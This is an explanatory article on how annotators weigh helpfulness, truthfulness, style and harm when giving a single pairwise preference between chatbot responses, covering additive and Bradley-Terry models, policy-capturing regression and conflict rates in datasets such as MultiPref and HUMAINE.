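# How annotators weigh competing criteria when they give a single preference

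## What is an annotator asked to decide when one preference covers everything?

In pairwise preference annotation, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses written by language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and marks the better one. Annotators may be paid workers, experts in a subject or volunteer users. Developers train chatbots on these choices, and the operators of public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots.

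In most projects, annotators give a single overall preference that has to cover several criteria at once: how useful the response is, whether it is true, how well it reads, and whether it could hurt anyone. The choice is easy when one response is better on every criterion. But sometimes the more useful response is the one with a mistake, and the annotator has to weigh the mistake against the extra usefulness. Often the dataset records only which response the annotator preferred.

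### The task and its uses

The format of the decision varies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, gave annotators six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The scale had no middle option, but annotators could reject both responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a seven-language benchmark for testing AI judges, had annotators choose A, B or a tie five times for each pair, once for each of four criteria and once for overall quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, had annotators rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 comparisons.

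That OpenAI project produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using labels from about 40 contractors. The team first trained a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number, to give higher numbers to the responses annotators preferred. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with that number as the score. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Through the reward model, the trade-offs the contractors made shaped the assistant's behaviour.

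Leaderboards collect the same kind of choice but don't train a model on it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a public website where a user types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one before learning their names. The site, now called Arena, turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula explained below. Arena's *FAQ* adds that only votes on anonymous models count. The ranking also influences model development. Companies test unreleased models on the site and, according to Arena's *How It Works*, receive some of the users' feedback.

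### One pair of answers

Suppose a user wants a plan for a day trip by train. Response A gives an hour-by-hour plan under short headings, with places to eat, but it includes a return train that does not exist. Response B only names three sights and advises the user to check the timetable. Everything in B is correct, but it leaves most of the planning to the user.

The definitions OpenAI gave its annotators in 2022 work well enough for three of the four criteria. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful one contains accurate information and does not mislead. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. The fourth criterion, style, covers wording, length and layout. OpenAI did not list style separately, but included writing clearly and not rambling under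 helpfulness. Mikhailov and colleagues use "naturalness" instead, meaning which response is more human-like, while Wang and colleagues split style into clarity, complexity and verbosity.

Other criteria overlap too. A response that lists a nonexistent train is untruthful, and it is also unhelpful to someone trying to catch that train. For the arithmetic, though, suppose an annotator scores the two responses separately on each criterion and subtracts. A is ahead by 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.3 on style, behind by 0.4 on truthfulness, and level on harm.

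### From criteria to a choice

The simplest account of what happens next is an additive model. The annotator attaches a weight to each criterion, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results to get the response's utility. Only the difference between the two utilities matters for the choice:

utility gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here each d is A's score minus B's score on one criterion, and each w is the weight on that criterion. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use this form, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Two annotators who agree on every score can still disagree about the winner:

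| Criterion | A minus B | First annotator's weight | Contribution | Second annotator's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.6 | 0.3 | +0.18 | 0.2 | +0.12 |
| Truthfulness | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Style | +0.3 | 0.2 | +0.06 | 0.1 | +0.03 |
| Avoidance of harm | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Utility gap | | | **+0.12** | | **−0.05** |

The first annotator picks A and the second picks B. Neither misread anything and both noticed the nonexistent train, but they disagree about how much it should count. For this pair, B wins whenever the weight on truthfulness exceeds 1.5 times the weight on helpfulness plus 0.75 times the weight on style.

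People are not adding machines, and the same annotator may choose differently on another day. The Bradley-Terry model, an old tool for analysing paired comparisons, allows for this by turning the gap into a probability:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap))

k × gap is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses. When the log-odds are zero, both responses are equally likely to win. The constant k sets how closely choices follow the gap. The better response nearly always wins when k is very large, and the choice is almost random when k is near zero. If k is ten, the first annotator's log-odds are 1.2 and A wins 77% of the time. The second annotator's are −0.5, and A wins 38% of the time.

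Reward models rest on the same formula. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs so that the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. For a preferred response and a rejected one, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(reward of preferred − reward of rejected)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the same one as above. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. Nothing in it refers to helpfulness or truth. A reward model that fits the first annotator perfectly learns a difference of 1.2 for this pair, and a great many combinations of scores and weights would produce that number. Pooling annotators muddies it further. If half the labels come from each of the two people above, A wins about 57% of the time, and the reward model settles on log-odds of roughly 0.3, which is neither person's view of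 the pair. To get at the weights, researchers have to look across many pairs that differ in different ways, usually by regression on the choices.

Some weights cannot be inferred even then. The responses in the day-trip pair do not differ on harm, so the harm term is zero whatever its weight. Suppose the first annotator's weight on harm tripled to 0.6 and the other weights halved. The gap would halve, and A would still win, but only 65% of the time. An observer who saw that 65% could not tell whether the annotator had these new weights or the original weights with a k of five instead of ten.

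Only pairs that differ in harm can show how annotators weigh it against other criteria, and common datasets contain few of them. In the benchmark from Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators rated 94.6% of pairs a tie on safety, partly because the guidelines told them to discard any example in which either model refused to respond. Wang and colleagues went further and had annotators skip every request for unsafe content, as well as requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. These exclusions applied whatever the user's intent, so they covered even a novelist asking how a character could improvise a bomb. Other projects collect separate labels for harm.

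### Dominance and conflict

One response dominates the other when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Any annotator who puts some positive weight on every criterion should then prefer it, whatever the exact weights. An annotator who puts zero weight on the only criterion that differs would be indifferent. A pair is in conflict when each response is better than the other on at least one criterion, as in the day-trip example, and the preference can then depend on the weights.

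Two annotators can prefer different answers without either making an error. Pan and colleagues give an example with two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. One names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. Of four pass-or-fail criteria, the fuller answer passes the first two and the short one passes the other two. If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the short one wins by the same margin. A rubric (a written list of criteria) that permits both sets of weights therefore does not determine a winner. Pan and colleagues count a strict preference for one answer as supported only when every permitted weighting gives the same result. By that test, a great deal of ordinary annotation is not supported by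 its own written criteria, because they set no limits on the weights.

The additive model assumes that criteria trade off at a constant rate, so enough helpfulness can always outweigh a given amount of falsehood. But some annotators may treat a serious error as disqualifying, however helpful the response is, and some written instructions require this.

### Written instructions, from 2022 to now

OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when these conflicted in the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The team was still looking for ways to prioritize those two during training as well, for instance by having the model refuse some requests, but worried that it might then learn to refuse innocent ones. Because annotators judged the finished assistant under a different order of priority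 from the one used to train the reward model, InstructGPT's published win rates are hard to read as a measure of how well the model learned the preferences it was trained on.

As an exception to the evaluation rule, annotators were to rate the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not seem high-stakes (therapy or legal advice, for example). When two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators had to give the lower rating to the one more likely to harm the end user, and call a tie if they could not tell. For borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to favour the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. Beyond that, they had to use their best judgment.

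In the day trip example, the stakes are low and A is a good deal more helpful, so the choice under the rule depends on whether one invented train makes a plan "slightly" less truthful. Two conscientious people could disagree about that. The training-time rule leaves much less room for disagreement, and A wins under it.

Anthropic, another AI developer, specified much less. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest response and largely let them decide what helpfulness meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful". It did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with dead web links. Annotators can't give weight to a falsehood they don't notice, however much they care about truth.

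The two companies also chose their annotators differently. OpenAI screened candidates partly on whether their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Anthropic looked for people who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues, and did not filter by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, interprets Anthropic's approach as treating annotators' judgments as evidence, and OpenAI's screening as consistent with extending the researchers' own judgment to more cases. When criteria conflict and the written rule doesn't say which should win, annotators screened for agreement probably weigh them somewhat as the researchers would.

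A guideline from 2025 is far longer and still leaves a gap in the middle. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each response on five scales and then rank the pair by a fixed order of priority:

1. helpfulness, which doubles as the overall rating
2. correctness and completeness
3. coherence and clarity
4. length, only as a tie-breaker
5. complexity of language, only as a tie-breaker

The first item on the list is the overall rating, which the guideline defines as one that accounts for all the other scales and any further quality they miss. The guideline gives no weights, so this item doesn't help the annotator combine the criteria. The second item doesn't settle the day trip example either, because it covers both following the request, where A is better, and factual accuracy, where B is better.

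The guideline is useful where it is specific. Under it, annotators should judge mistakes by their impact, not their number. In its example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. The first ranks higher because it correctly answers the user's question. When two responses seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one.

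Annotators wrote a short justification for each choice, which gives some idea of how they applied the criteria. About half of the justifications contain a word about correctness, about half contain one about clarity, and nearly a third contain one about length or detail. That last share is high for something that was supposed to matter only in ties. The count is crude, however, because "detailed" and "thorough" count as words about length, and an annotator who writes them may well mean that the response was complete.

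Other recent projects have stricter rules. In a blind comparison of answers for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators put correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied. Under that rule, B wins the day trip comparison. No set of fixed weights reproduces such a rule exactly if scores can vary by any amount, because a large enough advantage in style would always outweigh a small enough deficit in correctness. These annotators also had a reference answer to check against, which most annotators lack and which makes it much easier to put correctness strictly first.

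*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, has annotators score responses against written criteria, with guidelines for each type of prompt that adjust the balance between the criteria. When two responses get the same score, annotators compare them directly by overall user preference, without detailed criteria.

Some instructions are looser. The guidelines that Mikhailov and colleagues published in shortened form define overall quality as the response that is most helpful and satisfactory for the user, and include no rule for conflicts between criteria. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that use stored information about their users, picked the answer they would prefer to receive, and their instructions did not present more personalisation as better. Arena asks voters only which response they prefer in its help page *How to Compare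 AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, and elsewhere on its site suggests the answer that "best fits your needs". One argument for this approach is that the Arena voter wrote the prompt and knows what it was for, while a paid annotator has to guess. But a voter who is given no criteria has no particular reason to check details such as the train.

### What the annotator still has to settle

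Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrow the legal term "discretion" for the judgment that instructions leave to the annotator. They sort pairs of responses by which response each written principle favours. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, there is consensus and the annotator has nothing to decide. If two principles disagree, the annotator has to choose which one prevails. If no principle favours either response, the annotator may still prefer one for reasons that are not in the instructions.

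Judges face a similar problem, which helps explain why longer guidelines do not settle how annotators should weigh competing criteria. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or do not, from principles, which must be weighed against each other. "Skip any request for legal advice" is a rule, while "be accurate" and "be helpful" are principles. Even ranking principles by importance does not settle how large a lapse in one must be to outweigh a given gain in another. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and asks for health advice, where the principles are to be accurate, refer to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. One response assures the user of perfect health, another raises the possibility of a brain tumour, and others send the user to a doctor with varying degrees of alarm. The annotator's choice depends on how they order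 the three principles.

Even with an agreed order of criteria, the annotator would still have to set the scores. The annotator's choice of 0.4 rather than 0.1 for the missing train depends on whether they checked the timetable, how much time the project allowed and whether the error seemed likely to strand anyone. An annotator who doesn't mind falsehoods will choose A, and so will one who missed this falsehood.

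## How can hidden weights be recovered from choices?

From the 1950s on, psychologists showed clinicians, stockbrokers and other judges long series of cases, each described by the same few kinds of facts, and worked out from their judgments how heavily each kind counted. Researchers who study AI feedback now use much the same methods and run into much the same difficulties.

### The lens model and policy capturing

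The usual starting point is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to explain perception. In this model, a judge infers something that nobody can observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, from visible cues that are only loosely related to it, such as today's temperature. Similarly, few annotators reading the day-trip plan would check the timetable, but all of them can see the plan's exact departure time and tidy heading, and they may infer from these that the plan is sound.

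Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to clinical judgment in 1955, in a study that Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) use as their example in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four cues, all scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond used regression to relate the cues to each clinician's estimates and to the patients' results on a standard IQ test. He could then compare how much a clinician relied on each cue with how well that cue indicated IQ. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the test results was 0.47. An overall preference between two AI responses has no equivalent of the IQ test, so researchers can usually study only how much the annotator relies on each cue. Truthfulness is an exception, because someone can check a response's factual claims.

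Policy capturing estimates a judge's weights from many of their judgments. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) set out its standard form, in which a judgment is a weighted sum of the cues. Hoffman took "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures. Similarly, a formula can reproduce a judge's decisions without matching how the judge thinks, and two different-looking formulas can make identical predictions, so the recovered weights describe only the judge's choices.

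By 1971, several hundred studies had examined how people use information in judgment. *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) found that most researchers used either regression or Bayesian probability and had little contact with the other group. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers on the lens model. Participants made 88 judgments each on average, and a weighted sum of the cues had a mean correlation of 0.80 with a person's own judgments, which leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance comes from inconsistency, and some from cues that the researchers did not measure or that people combined in some way other than a weighted sum.

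### The regression on AI responses

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied policy capturing to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response and compared responses only within a conversation, to hold the prompt and the person constant.

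With pairwise votes, the choice takes the place of the score, and the analysis has four steps:

1. Measure each feature in both responses and subtract B's value from A's. The features can be simple counts, such as words or bullet points, human ratings on a criterion, or patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder picks out inside a language model.
2. Divide each difference by its standard deviation across all pairs, so that features in different units become comparable.
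3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable.
4. Read each coefficient as the change in log-odds when that feature's difference grows by one standard deviation and the other differences stay the same.

The regression has this form:

log-odds that A wins = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + (strength of A's model − strength of B's model)

The constant b₀ captures any habit of favouring the response in first position. The prompt doesn't need its own term, because anything it adds to both responses cancels in the subtraction. The prompt can still change how much a feature matters. For example, annotators may welcome length in a travel plan but find it annoying in a unit conversion.

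The regression includes strength terms because models differ in many ways at once. Suppose a strong model tends to write long answers and wins because they are accurate. Without the strength terms, the regression would attribute the effect of accuracy to length. Including them makes the length coefficient depend on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual for that model. Arena's "style control" is a version of this regression.

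A coefficient of 0.25 for length means that a response one standard deviation longer than its rival, but otherwise equal, wins 56% of the time. The coefficient depends on both the annotator's weight and the constant k. If the first day-trip annotator has a k of ten, the coefficients (with scores in their original units) are 3 for helpfulness, 3 for truthfulness and 2 for style. With a k of five, they are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The ratios between the coefficients are the same in both cases, and these ratios are what we can learn about the weights from the choices.

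Researchers can repeat cases to see how much of the noise is inconsistency. Hoffman's judges rated the same profiles again after several days. For the two who judged intelligence, the correlations between the first and second ratings were 0.88 and 0.84.

Estimating weights from choices takes many judgments. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each, and Chen and colleagues could estimate individual weights only poorly. For this reason, most analyses of AI feedback pool many annotators, so the coefficients describe the group.

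### What controlled edits add

The regression shows which features correlate with winning, but not whether they cause it. Suppose annotators care about accuracy and not about length, but nobody has measured accuracy. Suppose also that one standard deviation of accuracy adds 1.0 to the log-odds of winning, and that responses one standard deviation longer are on average a quarter of a standard deviation more accurate. Length will then have a coefficient of about 0.25. Holding the prompt and the model fixed does not remove this problem, because the same model can produce a long, accurate answer on one attempt and a short, inaccurate one on the next.

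A controlled edit can remove it. A researcher could take response A from the day-trip pair and replace the nonexistent train with a real one, changing nothing else. The researcher would then randomly assign annotators to compare either the original or the corrected version with response B. If A won 62% of the time with the invented train and 80% with the real one, the correction would have raised A's log-odds of winning by 0.9, and only the correction or chance could explain the difference. Showing the two versions of A side by side would be simpler, but it would draw attention to the train.

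Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, applied this logic to many features at once. Two stockbrokers rated invented companies on 11 factors, such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margins, each with only two possible values. All the combinations would have made 2,048 companies, so Slovic used a balanced set of 128, which required him to assume that patterns involving three or more factors hardly mattered. He set the values so that the factors didn't rise and fall together as they do in real companies. The brokers thought of themselves as similar, yet their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32.

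Changing one feature of a text without changing others is harder than changing one number in a table of stock data. A longer answer almost always contains more information, and an answer padded without adding any is unlike most long answers. Experiments with edited answers also don't show how often the feature differs in real use or which other features tend to accompany it. Brunswik wanted researchers to study cases like those people actually meet, a principle that Kaufmann and colleagues say many later studies neglected. In the collection that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, 62% of the laboratory tasks had uncorrelated cues, while every field task had some correlation between cues. Edited answers are better evidence on whether annotators reward a feature at all, but researchers still need natural pairs to learn how the feature affects an actual leaderboard or training set.

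### Misreading the coefficients

The effects of correlated features are hard to separate, even when the analyst has measured all of them. If longer responses nearly always have more headings, the analyst can estimate the combined effect of length and headings fairly well, but not how much each contributes. A few unusual pairs of responses can shift most of the estimated effect from one feature to the other.

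Regression coefficients can be misleading when cues are correlated. Hoffman borrowed a textbook example in which one cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgments, another has none, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them coefficients of 0.8 and −0.57. If the first cue were length and the second were headings, a reader might conclude that annotators strongly dislike headings. Hoffman pointed out that the second coefficient would be negative even if the judge had never seen that cue. He proposed multiplying each coefficient by the cue's correlation with the judgments and dividing by the proportion of variance that the regression explains, which gives the two cues weights of 1 and 0. People may also switch between overlapping cues, relying on headings in one case and length in the next, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a single set of weights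 cannot represent this.

If a criterion never differs within pairs, like harm in the day-trip example, its weight can't be measured. Software may drop the criterion from the output, and readers can easily take its absence to mean that annotators don't care about it. Having only a few informative pairs can also mislead. If a dataset has just twelve pairs with a safety gap, the responses in those pairs differ in nothing else, and the safer response wins all twelve, the best-fitting coefficient for safety is infinite.

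When a gap is rare but not absent, its coefficient and its share of influence can give opposite impressions. Suppose one response is clearly safer than the other in 2% of pairs, and being safer is worth 1.5 in log-odds. Length differs in every pair, and one standard deviation of it is worth 0.25. If A is the safer or longer response as often as B is, the variance that each feature contributes to the log-odds is the average of its squared effect:

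safety: 0.02 × 1.5² = 0.045

length: 1 × 0.25² = 0.0625

Length contributes more variance than safety, but a safety gap, where it occurs, has six times the effect of one standard deviation of length. It raises a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 82%, while one standard deviation of length raises it to 56%. If the researcher added unsafe responses until 20% of pairs had a safety gap, the variance from safety would rise to 0.45, seven times that from length, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

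The variance is the right figure for predicting next month's leaderboard votes, and the coefficient is the right one for judging whether annotators would accept a dangerous answer in exchange for extra detail. However, the coefficient is harder to estimate precisely when the gap is rare. In a dataset of 1,000 such pairs, only 20 would have a safety gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the safety coefficient would run from roughly 0.4 to 2.6, compared with about 0.12 to 0.38 for length.

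Slovic found the same discrepancy among the stockbrokers he studied. For one of them, interactions, in which the meaning of one factor depended on another, explained 7% of the variance in the ratings. When Slovic added up the sizes of the effects instead of their squares, the interactions made up 27% of the total.

### When criteria do not simply add up

An additive model cannot represent how the broker used dividend yield, because it gives each criterion a fixed weight. He treated a high yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling, because it made up for weak earnings, but as a bad sign when margins were rising, because a growing company ought to be reinvesting its money.

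Annotators may combine criteria using non-linear rules, which are hard to capture. They may rule out any response with a serious error, or apply a threshold, ignoring style until a response is accurate enough. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 interview study by Keswani and colleagues on who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

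A weighted sum can fit a judge's ratings well even when the judge describes a more elaborate rule. In one of Hoffman's examples, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained that some of the scores counted only in pairs, when both were extreme. A model built to that description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. He may have used a simpler rule than he described, or most of the profiles may have been ordinary ones, on which the two rules agree. An annotator's veto would be easy to miss for the second reason, since it matters only in the few pairs where an otherwise better response contains a serious error.

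Birnbaum (1976) found that a cue affected people's predictions less when more cues were available. A weighted sum cannot produce this effect, but averaging the cues would. If annotators also average, a weight measured on responses that offer few cues could be too high for responses that offer more.

### Learning the rule from the ratings

Kitch and Shah developed a method that does not assume a weighted sum. It needs data in which people score several criteria and give an overall score. It assumes only that a higher score on one criterion, with the others unchanged, never lowers the overall score. This allows for vetoes and thresholds, but not for the stockbroker's view of dividends. The assumption is reasonable for truthfulness but poor for word count, since a longer response can be worse.

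The method looks for the function that minimises

prediction error + λ × distance from the nearest weighted sum

where both terms are average squared differences. When λ is infinite, the result is a weighted sum. When λ is zero, the function can take any shape that never decreases. Kitch and Shah fit the function with 20 values of λ on three quarters of the data, keep the value that gives the smallest error on the remaining quarter, and then refit on everything. They proved that the method can learn any non-decreasing rule given enough data, and that it does nearly as well as linear regression when the rule really is linear.

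They also proved that a linear fit can put two criteria in the wrong order of importance, even when the data contain no noise. The cause is an imbalance in the sample. Suppose a reviewer gives a response 1 if it is both accurate and readable and 0 otherwise, so that the two criteria matter equally. Of the fifty responses in the sample, ten are accurate and readable, thirty are only accurate and ten are only readable. The best-fitting weighted sum of the kind Kitch and Shah analyse, which has no constant term, gives accuracy a weight of 0.14 and readability 0.43. Readability looks three times as important only because the sample has more responses that are accurate but unreadable than responses that are readable but inaccurate.

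On 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, each with ratings on six criteria, the method reduced the error in predicting the overall rating by only 12% compared with linear regression. Most of the error was noise that no non-decreasing function of the six ratings could remove. The method eliminated 69% of the error that such a function could remove. It also learned a pattern that fixed weights would have hidden. With the other ratings at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference to the predicted overall rating, but raising it from four to five made almost none.

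Peer review departed from a weighted sum in another way. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 0 to 10. Of the values of λ tried, zero was best and the pure weighted sum had the largest error. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall score by about 0.4 when the other two were scored 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were scored 3 or 4. Contribution supplied 47% of the predictive power, a share of influence that depends partly on how much the scores vary.

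Individual reviewers' overall scores also differed from those the common rule would give, by a median of 0.8 points. In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average scores, replacing each overall score with the one the rule gives for that reviewer's criterion scores changed 16% of decisions. Some reviewers may have had good reasons for differing that the three criteria did not cover.

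These results cast doubt on a weighted sum as a general account of how people reach an overall score, but they don't settle how annotators choose between two responses. Reviewers fill in the criterion scores themselves and may adjust them to fit a verdict they have already reached. A simpler explanation for the jump from 0.4 to 1.2 is that reviewers might compute a weighted sum and then spread the good papers further apart on the ten-point scale. Each criterion point would then seem to count for more near the top, but the order of any two papers wouldn't change, so pairwise choices would still follow a weighted sum.

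For pairwise preferences, a more direct test is to make two edits separately and then together. Suppose better formatting raises an accurate travel plan's win rate against a rival plan from 50% to 60%, and adding a nonexistent train to the unformatted plan lowers the win rate to 12%. If the criteria add up, formatting should raise the flawed plan's win rate to about 17%. A win rate that stayed near 12% would suggest a veto or a threshold. Telling 12% from 17% reliably would take close to 800 comparisons for each version of the plan.

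## How often do criteria conflict, and which one wins?

Most preference datasets record only the overall choice, so they don't show how often the criteria conflicted. In two recent datasets, the same person judged the responses on each criterion and also picked an overall winner. Researchers can therefore find the pairs in which different responses did better on different criteria and check which response won overall.

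### MultiPref and HUMAINE

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Two were experts and two were crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 annotators, according to Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) in *ResponseRank*. The annotators often disagreed. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that the more popular response received 63% of the votes on average, where the lowest possible share is 50%.

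HUMAINE is a larger project from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 participants in the US and UK who compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three turns, the participant named the better model, or a tie, on five questions. Four covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The fifth asked for the overall winner.

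HUMAINE has no separate question about truth, so in the day-trip example the nonexistent train would count against response A under trust, which includes reliability, and perhaps under task performance too. The project paired models whose matchups looked hardest to predict, which probably produced more close calls than random pairing would.

### How often one response dominates

Pan and colleagues analysed a later release of HUMAINE with 30,425 comparisons. In 78% of them, one response dominated the other on the participant's own ratings of the four criteria. They also publish totals for several decision rules, and subtracting these totals from one another gives a fuller breakdown. The last column covers only strict verdicts, which name a winner.

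| Criteria won by each response | Share of comparisons | Overall tie | Strict verdicts for the response that won fewer criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 17.3% | 0.5% | 0 of 5,237 |
| 3 to 0, one tied | 20.1% | 1.5% | 0 of 6,018 |
| 2 to 0, two tied | 25.4% | 4.5% | 59 of 7,395 (0.8%) |
| 1 to 0, three tied | 15.2% | 18.0% | 137 of 3,787 (3.6%) |
| 3 to 1 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 28 of 723 (3.9%) |
| 2 to 1, one tied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 263 of 2,002 (13.1%) |
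| Equal numbers, or all tied | 12.2% | 54.8% | does not apply |

The last row includes both conflicts and pairs that the participant rated equal on every criterion, so the criteria conflicted in at least 10% and at most 22% of comparisons.

The first four rows show the pairs with a dominant response, which should win under any set of positive weights. Participants picked the other response in 196 of 22,437 strict verdicts, or 0.9%. Some of these may be slips, and others may reflect a quality that none of the four questions covered, such as humour, which Petrova and colleagues mention as a possible omission. Most of the 196 come from pairs in which only one criterion differed, where a small advantage in an unlisted quality could most easily change the result.

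Conflicts were also rare in MultiPref. Pan and colleagues studied 4,847 judgments by the 80 annotators who had done enough work to analyse individually. By the annotator's own ratings, one response dominated in 70% of these, and the annotator chose the other response in 0.7% of strict cases. Most of the remaining 30% ended in an overall tie. A trade-off between the three criteria could have decided the winner in the other 246 judgments, which make up 7% of all strict verdicts. Thirteen of the 80 annotators had no conflicts in their earlier work, although each had judged at least 50 pairs by then.

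### Who wins a conflict

In HUMAINE, the response that won more criteria usually won overall. When three criteria favored one response and the fourth favored the other, 3.9% of strict verdicts went against the majority. When two favored one response, one favored the other and the fourth was tied, 13.1% did. An earlier release, with 21,044 different comparisons, gives nearly the same figures, 4.4% and 13.8%.

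Participants did more than count criteria, though. A response that wins two criteria and loses one has the same net lead as a response that wins one and ties on the rest. If only the count mattered, upsets would be equally common in both cases, but they were nearly four times as common when a criterion opposed the leader as when none did. With a net lead of two, they were about five times as common. Evidently, one opposing criterion can sometimes outweigh two or three others.

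One criterion may outweigh a majority of the others because the participant cares more about it, or because the gap on it was large. HUMAINE's data can't separate these explanations, since it records which model won each criterion but not by how much. A participant who marked A ahead on three criteria and B ahead on trust may have been reacting to a slightly vague sentence from A, or to a train recommendation that would leave a family stranded. The three criteria also overlap a good deal. Someone who enjoyed one conversation more may have favored it on task performance, communication and flow for that reason alone.

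The two releases don't clearly show that a lone objection on safety is harder to override than other lone objections. In the later release, a response that won only on the trust, ethics and safety criterion still won overall in 14 of 225 strict verdicts (6.2%), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8%) for a response that won only on one of the other criteria. The earlier release shows the reverse, with 7 of 179 (3.9%) for this criterion and 19 of 418 (4.5%) for the others. The combined rates are 5.2% and 3.6%, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

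Even at the highest of these figures, participants overrode the trust objection about 94% of the time. But this is poor evidence about dangerous answers, because the criterion combines safety with transparency and reliability, and the conversations were mostly everyday requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking. Many of the objections could have been about a missing source or an overconfident tone.

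The published counts don't include separate upset rates for the other three criteria, but they show how often each of the four favored one model while the rest favored the other. This happened 238 times for trust, 216 for flow, 208 for communication and only 94 for task performance. Participants rarely judged a model better at the task but worse on everything else.

### Predicting one person's trade-offs

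If annotators have stable weights, their choices in a few past conflicts should help predict how they will resolve new ones. Suppose an annotator picks a slightly more helpful response over a slightly more truthful one, and the two don't differ in harm. In the additive model, this annotator must give helpfulness more weight than truthfulness, and should choose the same way the next time those two criteria conflict by equal amounts.

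Pan and colleagues used the early choices of MultiPref's 80 annotators to predict their later ones. For each annotator, they took up to four of the earliest conflicts between criteria and worked out every set of weights that fitted the person's choices. They predicted a later verdict only if all those sets gave the same winner. This produced predictions for 110 pairs that dominance could not decide. The annotator had named a winner in 106 of these pairs, and the prediction was wrong in 16 of the 106 (15%).

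The error rate did not fall when the method had more conflicts to learn from. It got 5 of 61 predictions wrong with a limit of one conflict per annotator, and 16 of 95 wrong with a limit of eight. At the higher limit, there were also four annotators for whom no fixed set of positive weights could reproduce even the choices the method had learned from. These numbers are small, and a single careless click can make a person's choices impossible to fit. Still, the most likely explanation is that people don't apply one set of weights to everything. An annotator might reasonably forgive a wrong date in a birthday poem but reject a medical answer for the same mistake.

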